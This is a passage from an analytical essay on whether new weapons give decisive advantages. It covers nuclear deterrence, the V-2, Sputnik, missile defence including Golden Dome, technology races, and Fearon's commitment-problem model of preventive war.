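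Each example is less clear than it looks. Libya was years from having a bomb. Moscow controlled the codes for the missiles in Ukraine, and Ukraine would have needed time, money and a willingness to defy both Russia and the United States to turn them into a force of its own. Nobody invaded North Korea between 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had an alliance with China and enough artillery to do terrible damage to Seoul.

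No country has conquered a nuclear-armed state, while some states that gave up the bomb or never had it have been conquered. But trying to build the bomb invites attack, so a state may be in more danger while building it than before it started. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

### Does the larger arsenal win?

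Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, argues in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that a bigger arsenal matters even when retaliation is certain. He reasons that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a crisis, so its opponent is more likely to back down. In an earlier study of fifty-two pairings of nuclear states in crises, he found that the state with more warheads got its way more often.

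In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counted threats meant to make another state give something up. According to the figures Preble and Ruiz quote, these threats succeeded 16 per cent of the time when only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, and 33 per cent of the time when the threatening state had none.

The findings are more compatible than they seem, because Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at demands for change, while a state can win one of Kroenig's crises by keeping what it already has. Both counts are hard to interpret. Nuclear powers may make harder demands, and a frightened government may give way before anyone threatens it. Kroenig's crises are also few, and many involve the same two countries.

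Preble and Ruiz, writing for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, examine the records of particular crises. In October 1962 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but Kennedy told his advisers, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." He later said that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". He ended the crisis by promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, the vulnerable type that Wohlstetter had criticised. The Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, who did not know about the secret agreement, believed that American nuclear superiority had made the Soviets back down.

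In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri river and killed 31 people. China had tested its first nuclear bomb only five years earlier. That August a Soviet diplomat who worked for the KGB asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. China began to take the threat seriously after the director of the CIA revealed that the Soviets had also been asking other governments about such an attack. In October China's leaders left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert.

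The Soviet Union did not attack China. Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued that a few nuclear weapons would "hardly annihilate" a country of China's size, and that the Chinese would go on fighting. Kroenig counts the crisis as a success for nuclear threats because China agreed to talks it had been refusing. Preble and Ruiz object that China gave up nothing else, and the two countries did not settle the border until after 1991.

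Agreeing to talk was still a concession, though a small one for such a large advantage. Preble and Ruiz also say that singular events cannot yield general laws, yet they draw the fairly general conclusion that superior powers could frighten opponents but not compel them. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that, in the two crises with the best records, the stronger side still had to bargain and its superiority did not make its leaders willing to strike. The Soviet Union did not start a preventive war in 1969, although it had almost every motive for one that the argument lists, including a far larger arsenal and a hostile neighbour that it had good reason to expect would grow stronger.

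### The five questions

1. **Could the target block the weapon?** No. Defences could have shot down some bombers, and no missile defence has yet been able to protect a country against a large attack.
2. **How long was the lead time?** The United States was three years ahead with the hydrogen bomb. It kept a large advantage until the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union was building a force that could survive an attack.
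3. **Could the holder make and deliver enough?** Yes, many times over. Finding and destroying all of the other side's weapons was the harder task, and probably no state has been able to count on it since the early 1960s.
4. **What did the holder do with the advantage?** It deterred attacks and sometimes made threats, which won little. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.
5. **How did the side without it fare?** China, Egypt, Syria and Argentina all survived wars with nuclear powers, mostly by fighting for limited aims. Iraq's government did not survive, and Ukraine has lost territory to a nuclear-armed neighbour, in both cases to conventional armies.

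## Rockets, satellites and missile defence

The missiles that carry most of the world's nuclear warheads descend from the V-2, a German rocket that nobody could shoot down but that hardly affected the Second World War. In 1957 a much larger Soviet rocket put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Prominent Americans concluded that whoever controlled space would control the Earth, but they were wrong, at least for the decades that followed. The United States has since tried more than once to build a missile shield and is now trying again.

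### The V-2

Germany fired its first V-2 at London on 8 September 1944. The rocket weighed 12.5 tonnes at launch and could carry a one-tonne warhead 320 kilometres. It fell faster than sound, so its victims could not hear it coming, and no gun or fighter could hit it. Crews fired it from mobile launchers, which Allied aircraft seldom caught. Aspects of History's *The V2* concludes that all this made the rockets "impossible to stop".

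Germany launched nearly 3,200 V-2 rockets, according to Weapons and Warfare, including about 1,400 at Britain and 1,600 at Antwerp, the port that supplied the Allied armies. They killed about 2,750 people in Britain, or about two for each rocket aimed there, and probably more in Belgium. One rocket killed 567 people in and around an Antwerp cinema, but the port kept working.

All the V-2s together carried about 3,000 tonnes of explosive. On 12 March 1945 the RAF dropped some 4,800 tons of bombs on Dortmund in a single raid, and nearly all the bombers returned and could be used again. The V-2 also often missed by kilometres. Germany fired eleven at a bridge over the Rhine that the Americans had captured, and none hit it.

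A V-2 cost about 100,000 marks at the start of 1944 and 50,000 by the end of the war. A V-1 flying bomb cost about 5,000 and carried nearly as much explosive, so Germany was paying ten to twenty times as much per weapon to get past the defences. The extra cost was justified only if the defences were stopping at least nine in ten V-1s. They did so on their best days, such as 28 August 1944, but destroyed fewer than half over the whole campaign.

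Germany could not make enough V-2s to affect the outcome of the war, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen*. Concentration camp prisoners assembled the rockets underground, and more people probably died making them than were killed in V-2 attacks. An atomic warhead would have made the V-2 terrifying, but Germany had no atomic bombs, and the American bombs of 1945 weighed over four tonnes, too much for the rocket to carry.

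### Sputnik

The Soviet R-7 rocket that launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957 gave more reason for alarm than the satellite itself, an 84-kilogram metal ball with a radio inside. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, and a warhead needs about 7 to reach another continent, so a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can throw a heavier load from Russia to the United States. The R-7 had first flown its full range that August. Its dummy warhead had broken up during re-entry, which a satellite did not need to survive.

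A month later the Soviet Union launched a half-tonne satellite with a dog on board. In December the rocket carrying the first American satellite rose about a metre and exploded on live television. Few people had been reassured when President Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota".

On 7 November 1957 a committee under the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither gave Eisenhower a secret report on the country's defences. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost the whole American bomber force on the ground. It proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of these proposals. The report's main findings soon reached the newspapers.

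Others worried about space itself. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in January 1958 that control of space meant control of the world, and that whoever controlled space could cause droughts and floods and divert the Gulf Stream. Homer Boushey, an air force general, wanted to put missiles on the Moon.

Space turned out to be a poor place to keep bombs. A warhead launched from the Moon would take about two days to arrive, and a satellite in low orbit passes over a given city at most a few times a day. A missile in a silo can reach that city in half an hour at any time, and mechanics can repair it.

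### The missile gap

In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged fears of a Soviet lead by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was too high, since it had only about six launch pads for its long-range missile, the R-7. By then the United States had several dozen Atlas missiles on land and about 80 Polaris missiles in submarines.

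The R-7 was an excellent space launcher, and its descendants still carry astronauts into orbit, but it was a bad weapon. It burned liquid oxygen, which boils away, so launch crews had to spend hours fueling it just before launch. Its pads were enormous and exposed. The Soviet Union deployed very few R-7s as weapons and waited for better missiles. As a result, its lead in weapons was much shorter than its lead in spaceflight. The R-7 and its American counterpart, Atlas, both entered service around the end of 1959.

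The Soviet Union stayed ahead in space for several more years. It hit the Moon with a probe in 1959, sent up the first man in 1961 and the first woman in 1963, and made the first spacewalk in 1965. Its lead in space didn't help it much on Earth. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave Berlin, but they stayed. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

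Khrushchev's boasts also gave the Americans a reason to arm. Kennedy learned in 1961 that the United States was ahead in missiles, but he went ahead with a large build-up, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The Soviet Union caught up around 1970, with newer missiles that owed little to Sputnik.

### What satellites were good for

Eisenhower had a reason for staying calm that he could not make public. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union, flying too high for its fighters to reach, and they had found no sign of large numbers of missiles. But the planes had covered only part of the country, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

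In August 1960, after more than a year of failures, an American satellite programme called Corona returned its first film. The satellite dropped the film in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule's parachute with a trailing hook. The first roll covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Over the next year, further rolls covered most of the places where long-range missiles could have been, and showed that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles, known as the missile gap, did not exist.

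Sputnik had helped to make satellite reconnaissance possible. The Soviet Union had flown it over dozens of countries without their permission, and none of them objected, so it was in a weak position to complain when American satellites did the same. In 1967 Johnson, by then president, told a private audience that space photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme. Before it, he said, needless fears had led the United States to build things it did not need.

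Satellites also eased the problem of inspection, which had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Governments could use them to count another country's missile silos and submarines without its permission. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, they agreed to verify the limits this way and not to interfere with each other's satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides went on to add thousands. Governments can also use the photographs that help them count silos to target them.

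The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from the Moon. It was probably easy to agree because such weapons offered little that a missile on the ground did not. In July 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres up had also damaged several satellites, including American and British ones. The treaty allows spy satellites and missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. It also allows conventional weapons in orbit, which became important when the United States began to consider putting missile interceptors there.

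### Why a shield can be dangerous

In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up defences against nuclear missiles. Kosygin thought such defences were harmless, since they only destroy weapons that someone has already fired, and he answered that defence was moral and attack was not. The worked example that follows shows what worried McNamara.

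Suppose an attacker fires 100 warheads, and the defender fires two interceptors at each. Every interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of success, and the two shots are independent. A warhead gets through only if both miss, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. On average, one of the 100 warheads will get through. The chance of stopping them all is about 37 per cent, the same as the chance of destroying all of an enemy's 100 weapons in a disarming strike that has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Even with this shield, which is much better than any in existence, the defender would probably lose at least one city if the attacker aimed each warhead at a different one.

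The attacker can get more warheads through by firing more of them or by using decoys. If it fires 200 and the defender still has 200 interceptors, each warhead faces only one shot, and 20 should get through instead of one. If instead 5 of the original 100 warheads are hidden among decoys so well that every interceptor misses them, about 6 get through in all, and firing a third interceptor at each warhead barely lowers that number.

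If the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 90 of its rival's 100 warheads on the ground, its 200 interceptors have only 10 warheads left to stop. Firing just two interceptors at each would stop all 10 about nine times in ten. A shield that is unreliable against a full attack may therefore work well against the warheads that survive a first strike. The rival cannot be sure that its retaliation would get through, so it has reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire them before they are destroyed.

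The effect of missile defence depends on what it protects. Interceptors around missile silos or command posts help a country retaliate after an attack, which makes attacking it less tempting, while interceptors that cover its cities make its own first strike safer. A rival looking at a network of radars and interceptors may find it hard to tell which purpose it serves.

By 1972 both governments had accepted most of McNamara's reasoning. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned space-based defences and allowed each country two sites, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one to protect missile silos in North Dakota and closed it within months of finishing it.

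### Reagan's initiative and Reykjavik

On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He disliked relying on the threat to kill millions of people for safety. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", studied lasers, particle beams and orbiting interceptors. Reagan admitted in the same speech that combining defences with offensive weapons could look like preparation for aggression.

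The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said within days that the Americans wanted to disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists advised their government that decoys, extra warheads and attacks on the orbiting stations would defeat the system at a fraction of its cost. Soviet weapons designers still got money for their own space weapons. In May 1987 they launched an 80-tonne test version of a laser battle station, which fired its engine in the wrong direction and fell into the Pacific.

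In 1985 Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze, who had helped to write both *NSC 68* and the Gaither report, set a sensible test for missile defence. A defence had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. The second condition is a version of Jervis's question about whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack. No system designed under the Strategic Defense Initiative met both conditions.

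In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik, and within two days they were discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that work on the American missile shield stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but offered to share the technology once it worked. Gorbachev doubted the offer, replying that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

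Reagan and Gorbachev failed to reach an agreement because of a missile defence system that did not exist. Reagan would have lost little by waiting ten years if he was right that the system would protect everybody, and Gorbachev had little to fear if the Soviet scientists were right that it was easy to defeat. But each had to allow for the possibility that it would work, and this was enough to prevent a deal. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped making other agreements depend on settling the dispute over missile defence, and that December the two countries banned a class of shorter-range missiles.

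The Russian analyst Pavel Podvig, who has studied Soviet records of the response to Reagan's missile defence programme, finds little support in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) for the belief of some Americans that the cost of competing with the programme brought down the Soviet Union. The programme had spent about $30 billion by 1993, when the US government renamed it and redirected it towards smaller threats.

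### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a few North Korean missiles. The interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests. On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far larger defence, with interceptors in orbit, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The project is now called Golden Dome. In a letter asking for an estimate of its cost, Senator Jeff Merkley called it a fundamental change of policy because it explicitly aimed to counter Russian and Chinese nuclear forces.

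The attraction of orbit is that an interceptor can hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release any decoys. The engines burn for only three to five minutes, however, and an interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time over the wrong part of the world. American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives estimates of how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to have one within reach of each North Korean missile:

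| North Korean missiles fired almost together | Interceptors, with no time to decide | Interceptors, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with liquid fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 4 with liquid fuel | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 with liquid fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 with solid fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 with solid fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid fuel makes such a difference because it burns faster. After detecting and tracking a launch, the defender has about 220 seconds to reach the liquid-fuelled missile but only about 120 to reach the solid-fuelled one. An interceptor spends some of that time accelerating, so against the solid-fuelled missile it can cover only about half the distance, and therefore a quarter of the area. Defending the same region then takes about four times as many interceptors.

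These figures favour the defence, because they assume that every interceptor works and leave out Alaska and the northern cities of the mainland. The American Physical Society estimates that one extra missile costing about $20 million could force the defender to spend roughly a thousand times as much. Rockets have become much cheaper since the studies behind that ratio, and the society accepts that this could cut the cost of interceptors by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold cut would still leave the defender spending about a hundred times as much as the attacker.

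The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, with about 60 per cent of that going to interceptors in orbit. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten targets at once. They would orbit so low that they would fall out of orbit in about five years, so the United States would have to replace about 1,500 a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system. Without the orbiting interceptors, the cost would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), but the system would no longer do what the order asked.

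General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says that outsiders do not understand the design. Outsiders have had little chance to learn about it because the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office. His estimate differs from outside ones partly because he seems to be planning a smaller system. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September he said the priorities were stopping attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, would mostly connect existing equipment, and newer technology would follow by 2035.

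Twelve companies have passed ground tests for Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors, and flight tests start in 2027. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put the interceptors into production if they cost too much. The command system has passed several tests, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), though officials have released few details. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion, but in November Senate appropriators objected to how the Pentagon was funding the rest and asked for an independent cost estimate.

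The narrower aims are more realistic, and protecting leaders so that they can order retaliation could be stabilising, but Russia and China have no reason to rely on that. *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) describes a joint statement in which they accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first. In May 2026 they called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*). A Russian diplomat told the United Nations in October that the United States would soon put weapons in space (Vesti.ru, *МИД*).

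Some of what Russia and China say about American missile defence is propaganda. Both countries have missile defences of their own, and American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Putting such a weapon in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty. But both countries have also spent a lot of money on getting past American defences. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a gliding warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. China has dug more than 300 new missile silos since about 2020, though it may have had other reasons for doing so. A missile defence protects a country only if it is almost perfect, but rivals start to respond as soon as they think it might work.

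### The five questions

1. **Could the target block the weapon?** Nobody could stop a V-2 in flight, and nobody can yet stop a large attack by long-range missiles.
2. **How long was the lead time?** Germany had the V-2 to itself until the war ended, eight months after the first launch. The Soviet Union put up a satellite four months before the United States did, but it had almost no lead with missiles in service.
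3. **Could the holder make and deliver enough?** Germany made thousands of V-2s, but each carried only a tonne of explosive. The Soviet Union had about six R-7s ready to use when Americans had feared hundreds. For a shield in orbit, this is probably the hardest question of the five.
4. **What did the holder do with the advantage?** Germany bombarded London and Antwerp. Khrushchev made threats over Berlin that got him very little.
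5. **How did the side without it fare?** Britain and Belgium were on the winning side within months. The United States was ahead in missiles by 1961 and landed men on the Moon in 1969. No country has yet had to face a rival with a shield that works.

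## What the cases share and where they differ

In six of the seven cases, the target could not reliably block the new weapon when it first appeared, but most of the targeted states survived.

| Case | Could the target block it? | Lead time | Could the holder deliver enough? | What did the holder do? | How did the other side fare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege cannon | Not with a medieval wall; yes from about 1525 | 75 to 100 years for attackers in general, but no state had it alone | Large kingdoms could by the 1440s | Attacked, or won surrenders by threat | Constantinople and Granada fell; England lost Normandy; Naples recovered its king |
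| Colonial weapons | Seldom in open battle; often with the help of terrain or disease | A generation or more | Yes, with steam, railways and quinine; earlier, only with local allies | Conquered, or forced trade | Many states disappeared; China and Japan lost some freedom of action; Ethiopia won |
| Tanks | Yes, from the start | About two years | For a day or two in 1918; for weeks by 1940 | Attacked | Germany in 1918 and Iraq in 1991 survived defeat; France, which had tanks, fell |
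| Bombers | By day from 1940; at night, hardly before 1941 | A few years for attackers in general | Germany could not in 1940; the Allies could by 1944 | Threatened, then bombed | Czechoslovakia gave in; Britain held out; Germany and Japan lost the war |
| American atomic monopoly | Only in part | Four years | Not against the Soviet Union before 1949 | Bombed Japan, then held back | Japan surrendered; the Soviet Union built its own bomb |
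| Nuclear weapons on both sides | No | Three years for the hydrogen bomb | Yes, but not enough to be sure of disarming the other side | Deterred attacks; made threats that won little | China, Egypt, Syria and Argentina survived wars with nuclear powers |
| Rockets and satellites | No | Eight months for the V-2, four for the satellite | No | Bombarded cities; made threats over Berlin | Britain won its war; the United States overtook the Soviet Union |

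### Who lost their independence

The Byzantine, Aztec and Inca empires, Granada and the Mahdist state disappeared. Czechoslovakia, France and Ethiopia lost their independence for several years, as Germany and Japan did after 1945. In every case an army occupied the country. Japan comes closest to being an exception, because it surrendered before anyone had invaded its main islands.

Most of these states had no ally that could reach them in time, and few could harm the attacker's own country. The attacker wanted to rule them or replace their governments, but Britain mainly wanted trade from China, so it left the dynasty in place.

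Blocking was often the easiest response for a state with time to prepare. Pisa did it with a ditch and a bank of earth six years after the French invaded Italy, and Britain had a chain of radar stations less than five years after the Daventry test. Matching took longer. Industrial rivals usually needed between a few months and five years, Ethiopia about twenty years and Japan about forty. Retaliation could be quicker than either because a state could use forces it already had, such as the Soviet army in the late 1940s.

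France in 1940 is harder to fit with the other cases. It had allies and tanks to match Germany's, but it fell in six weeks because Germany used its tanks much better. Matching a weapon protects a state only if its army has also learned how to use it well.

Retaliation has the best record of the three. No nuclear-armed state has lost its independence to an invader, although that covers only a handful of states over about eighty years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it had the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but the breakup was not caused by an invasion.

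### Long leads and short ones

The colonial wars are the only cases in which the holders of a technology kept their rivals a generation or more behind. Siege cannon favoured attackers for about a century, but they helped any attacker who could afford them. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, explains why these two situations are easy to confuse. When one state learns to use a weapon before its rivals do, the balance of power shifts in its favour, but the offence–defence balance shifts only if attacking becomes easier relative to defending when everybody uses the weapon well. Germany's advantage in 1940 was mostly a lead in skill at using tanks, and its enemies later caught up. People often say that tanks favoured the attacker in the 1930s, but in the 1970s and 1980s many analysts thought that the tank armies facing each other across Germany favoured the defender.

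In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six technology races of the Cold War:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
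| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(Bostrom dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a weaker design, but the gap of 36 months runs to the comparable test of 1955.)

The median gap is 20 months, and Bostrom concludes that a few months to a few years is typical for projects of this kind. But the same two governments competed in all six races, and both had enormous budgets and good spies. Countries outside the contest took far longer. China, the third country to put a person into orbit, did so only in 2003. Most of the dates also mark a first success, which may come years before a usable force, as it did with the Soviet atomic bomb.

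Technological leads used to last much longer. China kept the secret of silk for thousands of years, partly by executing people who revealed it, and Europeans did not learn to make porcelain until the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Secrecy can still work for an idea that needs no factory. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers had discovered the main methods of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics independently discovered the same methods and published them in 1976 and 1978.

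*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter, includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks new technologies normally spread. A small group with an invention usually sells or leases it, because it earns more when more people use it. If the group keeps the invention to itself, the rest of the world will usually do more research and overtake the group. In wartime the group has a reason not to sell, since the buyer might be an enemy, but allies still gain by sharing, so a few large blocs end up with the technology. On this view, anyone who expects a lasting lead has to explain why that technology is unusual.

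Menelik's rifles fit Christiano's account well, since European governments sold or gave them to him for their own reasons. The atomic bomb fits less well. The United States worked on it with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, also an ally at the time, and the Soviets got the design through spies.

### Cost and reorganisation

Some weapons spread much faster than others. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), attributes the difference to two obstacles, money and organisation. The money needed depends on the price of each unit and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial technology is easier to buy or imitate. Organisation is an obstacle because a new way of fighting may change what an armed service sees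 as its main job, or threaten the people at the top of it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

His example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy, then the best in the world at fighting with battleships, invented the carrier in 1918 and expected its aircraft to act as spotters for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies changed naval warfare by using the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack on its own.

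The theory also fits much of the evidence from the seven cases. By the 1880s second-hand rifles were cheap, and Menelik could give them to his soldiers without rebuilding his army. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive, but an air force that could drop ordinary bombs could learn to drop atomic ones, so the main barriers have been money, materials and politics. Every great power of the 1930s could afford tanks. Forming armoured divisions was harder, because it meant taking tanks away from the infantry and letting commanders near the front make their own decisions. France had won the First World War with its existing methods and had more to unlearn than Germany, which had lost.

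A weapon that rivals can copy may have a different effect once both sides have it. Horowitz notes that machine guns helped attackers who faced opponents without them, as in the colonial wars. When both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped produce the stalemate on the Western Front.

### Does easier attack make war more likely?

Lieber tested the theory that war is more likely when technology favors attackers over defenders. He examined four innovations since 1850: railways, the new rifles and artillery of the nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons. In the usual version of the theory, technology that makes armies more mobile helps attackers, and technology that gives them more firepower helps defenders. Railways and tanks should therefore have made war more likely, while better guns and nuclear weapons should have made it less likely.

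Lieber found that the categories did not hold up well. According to Coletta's review of his book, *War and the Engineers*, governments could use greater mobility for defense as well as offense. Railways, for example, carried a defender's reserves to the front, while an invader left its own railheads behind as it advanced. States could also overcome firepower. Soldiers learned to take cover, and nuclear powers kept competing by taking risks in crises.

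Lieber also looked for evidence that beliefs about technology had pushed governments into war, and found little. He thinks politics mattered more, above all the chance to gain influence when the balance of power allowed it. The Second World War gives this view some support, because Hitler ordered an attack in the west in October 1939, months before he approved the plan that sent the tanks through the Ardennes.

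Stephen Van Evera of MIT, the theory's best-known defender, argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. He lists ten effects that follow when attackers have the advantage. For example, governments seize territory to make themselves safer, strike first, negotiate less and keep more secrets. He found support for this in ancient China, and in Europe and the United States since 1789. He argues that the balance between offense and defense depends on military doctrine, geography and diplomacy as well as weapons, so a test of weapons alone, like Lieber's, leaves out much of his theory.

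This broad definition has a drawback. Fearon objected to an earlier version of Van Evera's work, arguing that if the balance includes whether states band together against an aggressor, the theory comes close to claiming that war is rarer when governments act to prevent it.

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defend a stricter version. They compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces, for a whole war between two particular states. They assume that both sides use their weapons as well as possible, so French mistakes in 1940 are no evidence about the tank. They think analysts can estimate the balance with the methods that armed forces already use to predict the course of a campaign. *Correspondence* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998) is a set of letters in which Glaser, Kaufmann and Van Evera debate these definitions with three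 critics.

Their version is clearer than Van Evera's, but it is less useful to a government facing a new weapon, because the government cannot know how well either side will use it. Coletta reports that Lieber also expects powerful armies to learn quickly how to use what they have, but the French army of 1940 was powerful and had not learned to do so.

Fearon's own evidence is harder to reconcile with the theory that easier attack makes war more likely. He takes short wars between equals that end in decisive battles as a sign that attackers have the advantage. By this measure, attacking was easier between 1815 and 1914 than between 1648 and 1789, yet Europe had fewer and less destructive wars in the later period. He explains this by arguing that easier attack makes war riskier for rulers. An eighteenth-century king could fight over border provinces for years without much danger to his throne,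 but after Napoleon a lost war could bring an enemy army into the capital. Tchaouchev's finding that sieges became rarer near Constantinople after 1453 is consistent with his explanation. Fearon accepts that two other facts support the usual theory: great powers have not fought a major war with one another since they acquired nuclear weapons, and neighbours, who can reach each other easily, fight far more often than distant states.

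Some people go further and claim that the offence–defence balance hardly ever changes. War deaths per head worldwide have risen and fallen enormously since 1400 but show almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to air strikes. One possible reason is that every attacker must also defend what it takes, so a weapon that helps only with attack or only with defence is worth less than it seems.

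Death rates are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense, however, because they probably depend more on how much loss a society will accept before it stops fighting. Defenders had the advantage for most of the First World War, yet millions died. A flat trend over six centuries can also hide a shift that lasted for decades. That is long enough to destroy a state such as Granada, which fell before better fortresses could protect it.

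### Why an expected weapon can cause a war

A government may go to war over a weapon that its rival does not yet have. This is puzzling at first, because two sides that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that reflects those odds and spares them the losses of fighting.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that negotiations to avoid war may fail because of a commitment problem. In a commitment problem, both sides prefer a particular deal to war, but one side will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can force that side to keep the deal.

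Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. One state, the declining one, would win a war now with probability 0.7, but its rival is about to get a new weapon that will cut that probability to 0.2. Fighting a war destroys value worth 0.1 to the declining state.

- If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 in the first period, when its rival might give up everything to avoid a war. In the second period fighting would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the rival need not offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1.

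The declining state attacks. But if war also costs the rival 0.1, the rival can expect only 0.5 from fighting, and both states would do better with a deal that gave the declining state 1.4 in total and the rival 0.6. The declining state would have to receive 0.4 of its share in the second period, when it could get no more than 0.1.

A rival's ability to retaliate can remove the declining state's reason to fight. Suppose the rival can already inflict losses of 2 on the declining state in a war. Fighting now then yields 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, while even the worst possible peace, in which the rival takes everything, yields 0. With these odds, the declining state stops preferring war once its losses from fighting would exceed 0.4. But its own threats to fight also become less effective, so it may have to accept bad terms unless it can hurt its rival just as badly.

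The example assumes that both sides know the odds and the costs, care only about the average result, and weigh the two periods equally. It also assumes that they can divide the stake in any proportion, that the rising state makes the offers and cannot give away the source of its new strength, and that everyone is certain the weapon will arrive.

Fearon's own model runs over an endless series of periods. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rising state's chances of winning before and after its power grows, *c* the declining state's cost of war, and δ the weight that each period carries compared with the one before. The declining state attacks if

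δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

If governments care a great deal about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to 0. Even a fairly damaging war can then look worthwhile, because the state suffers the damage once but would lose ground in every period of peace.

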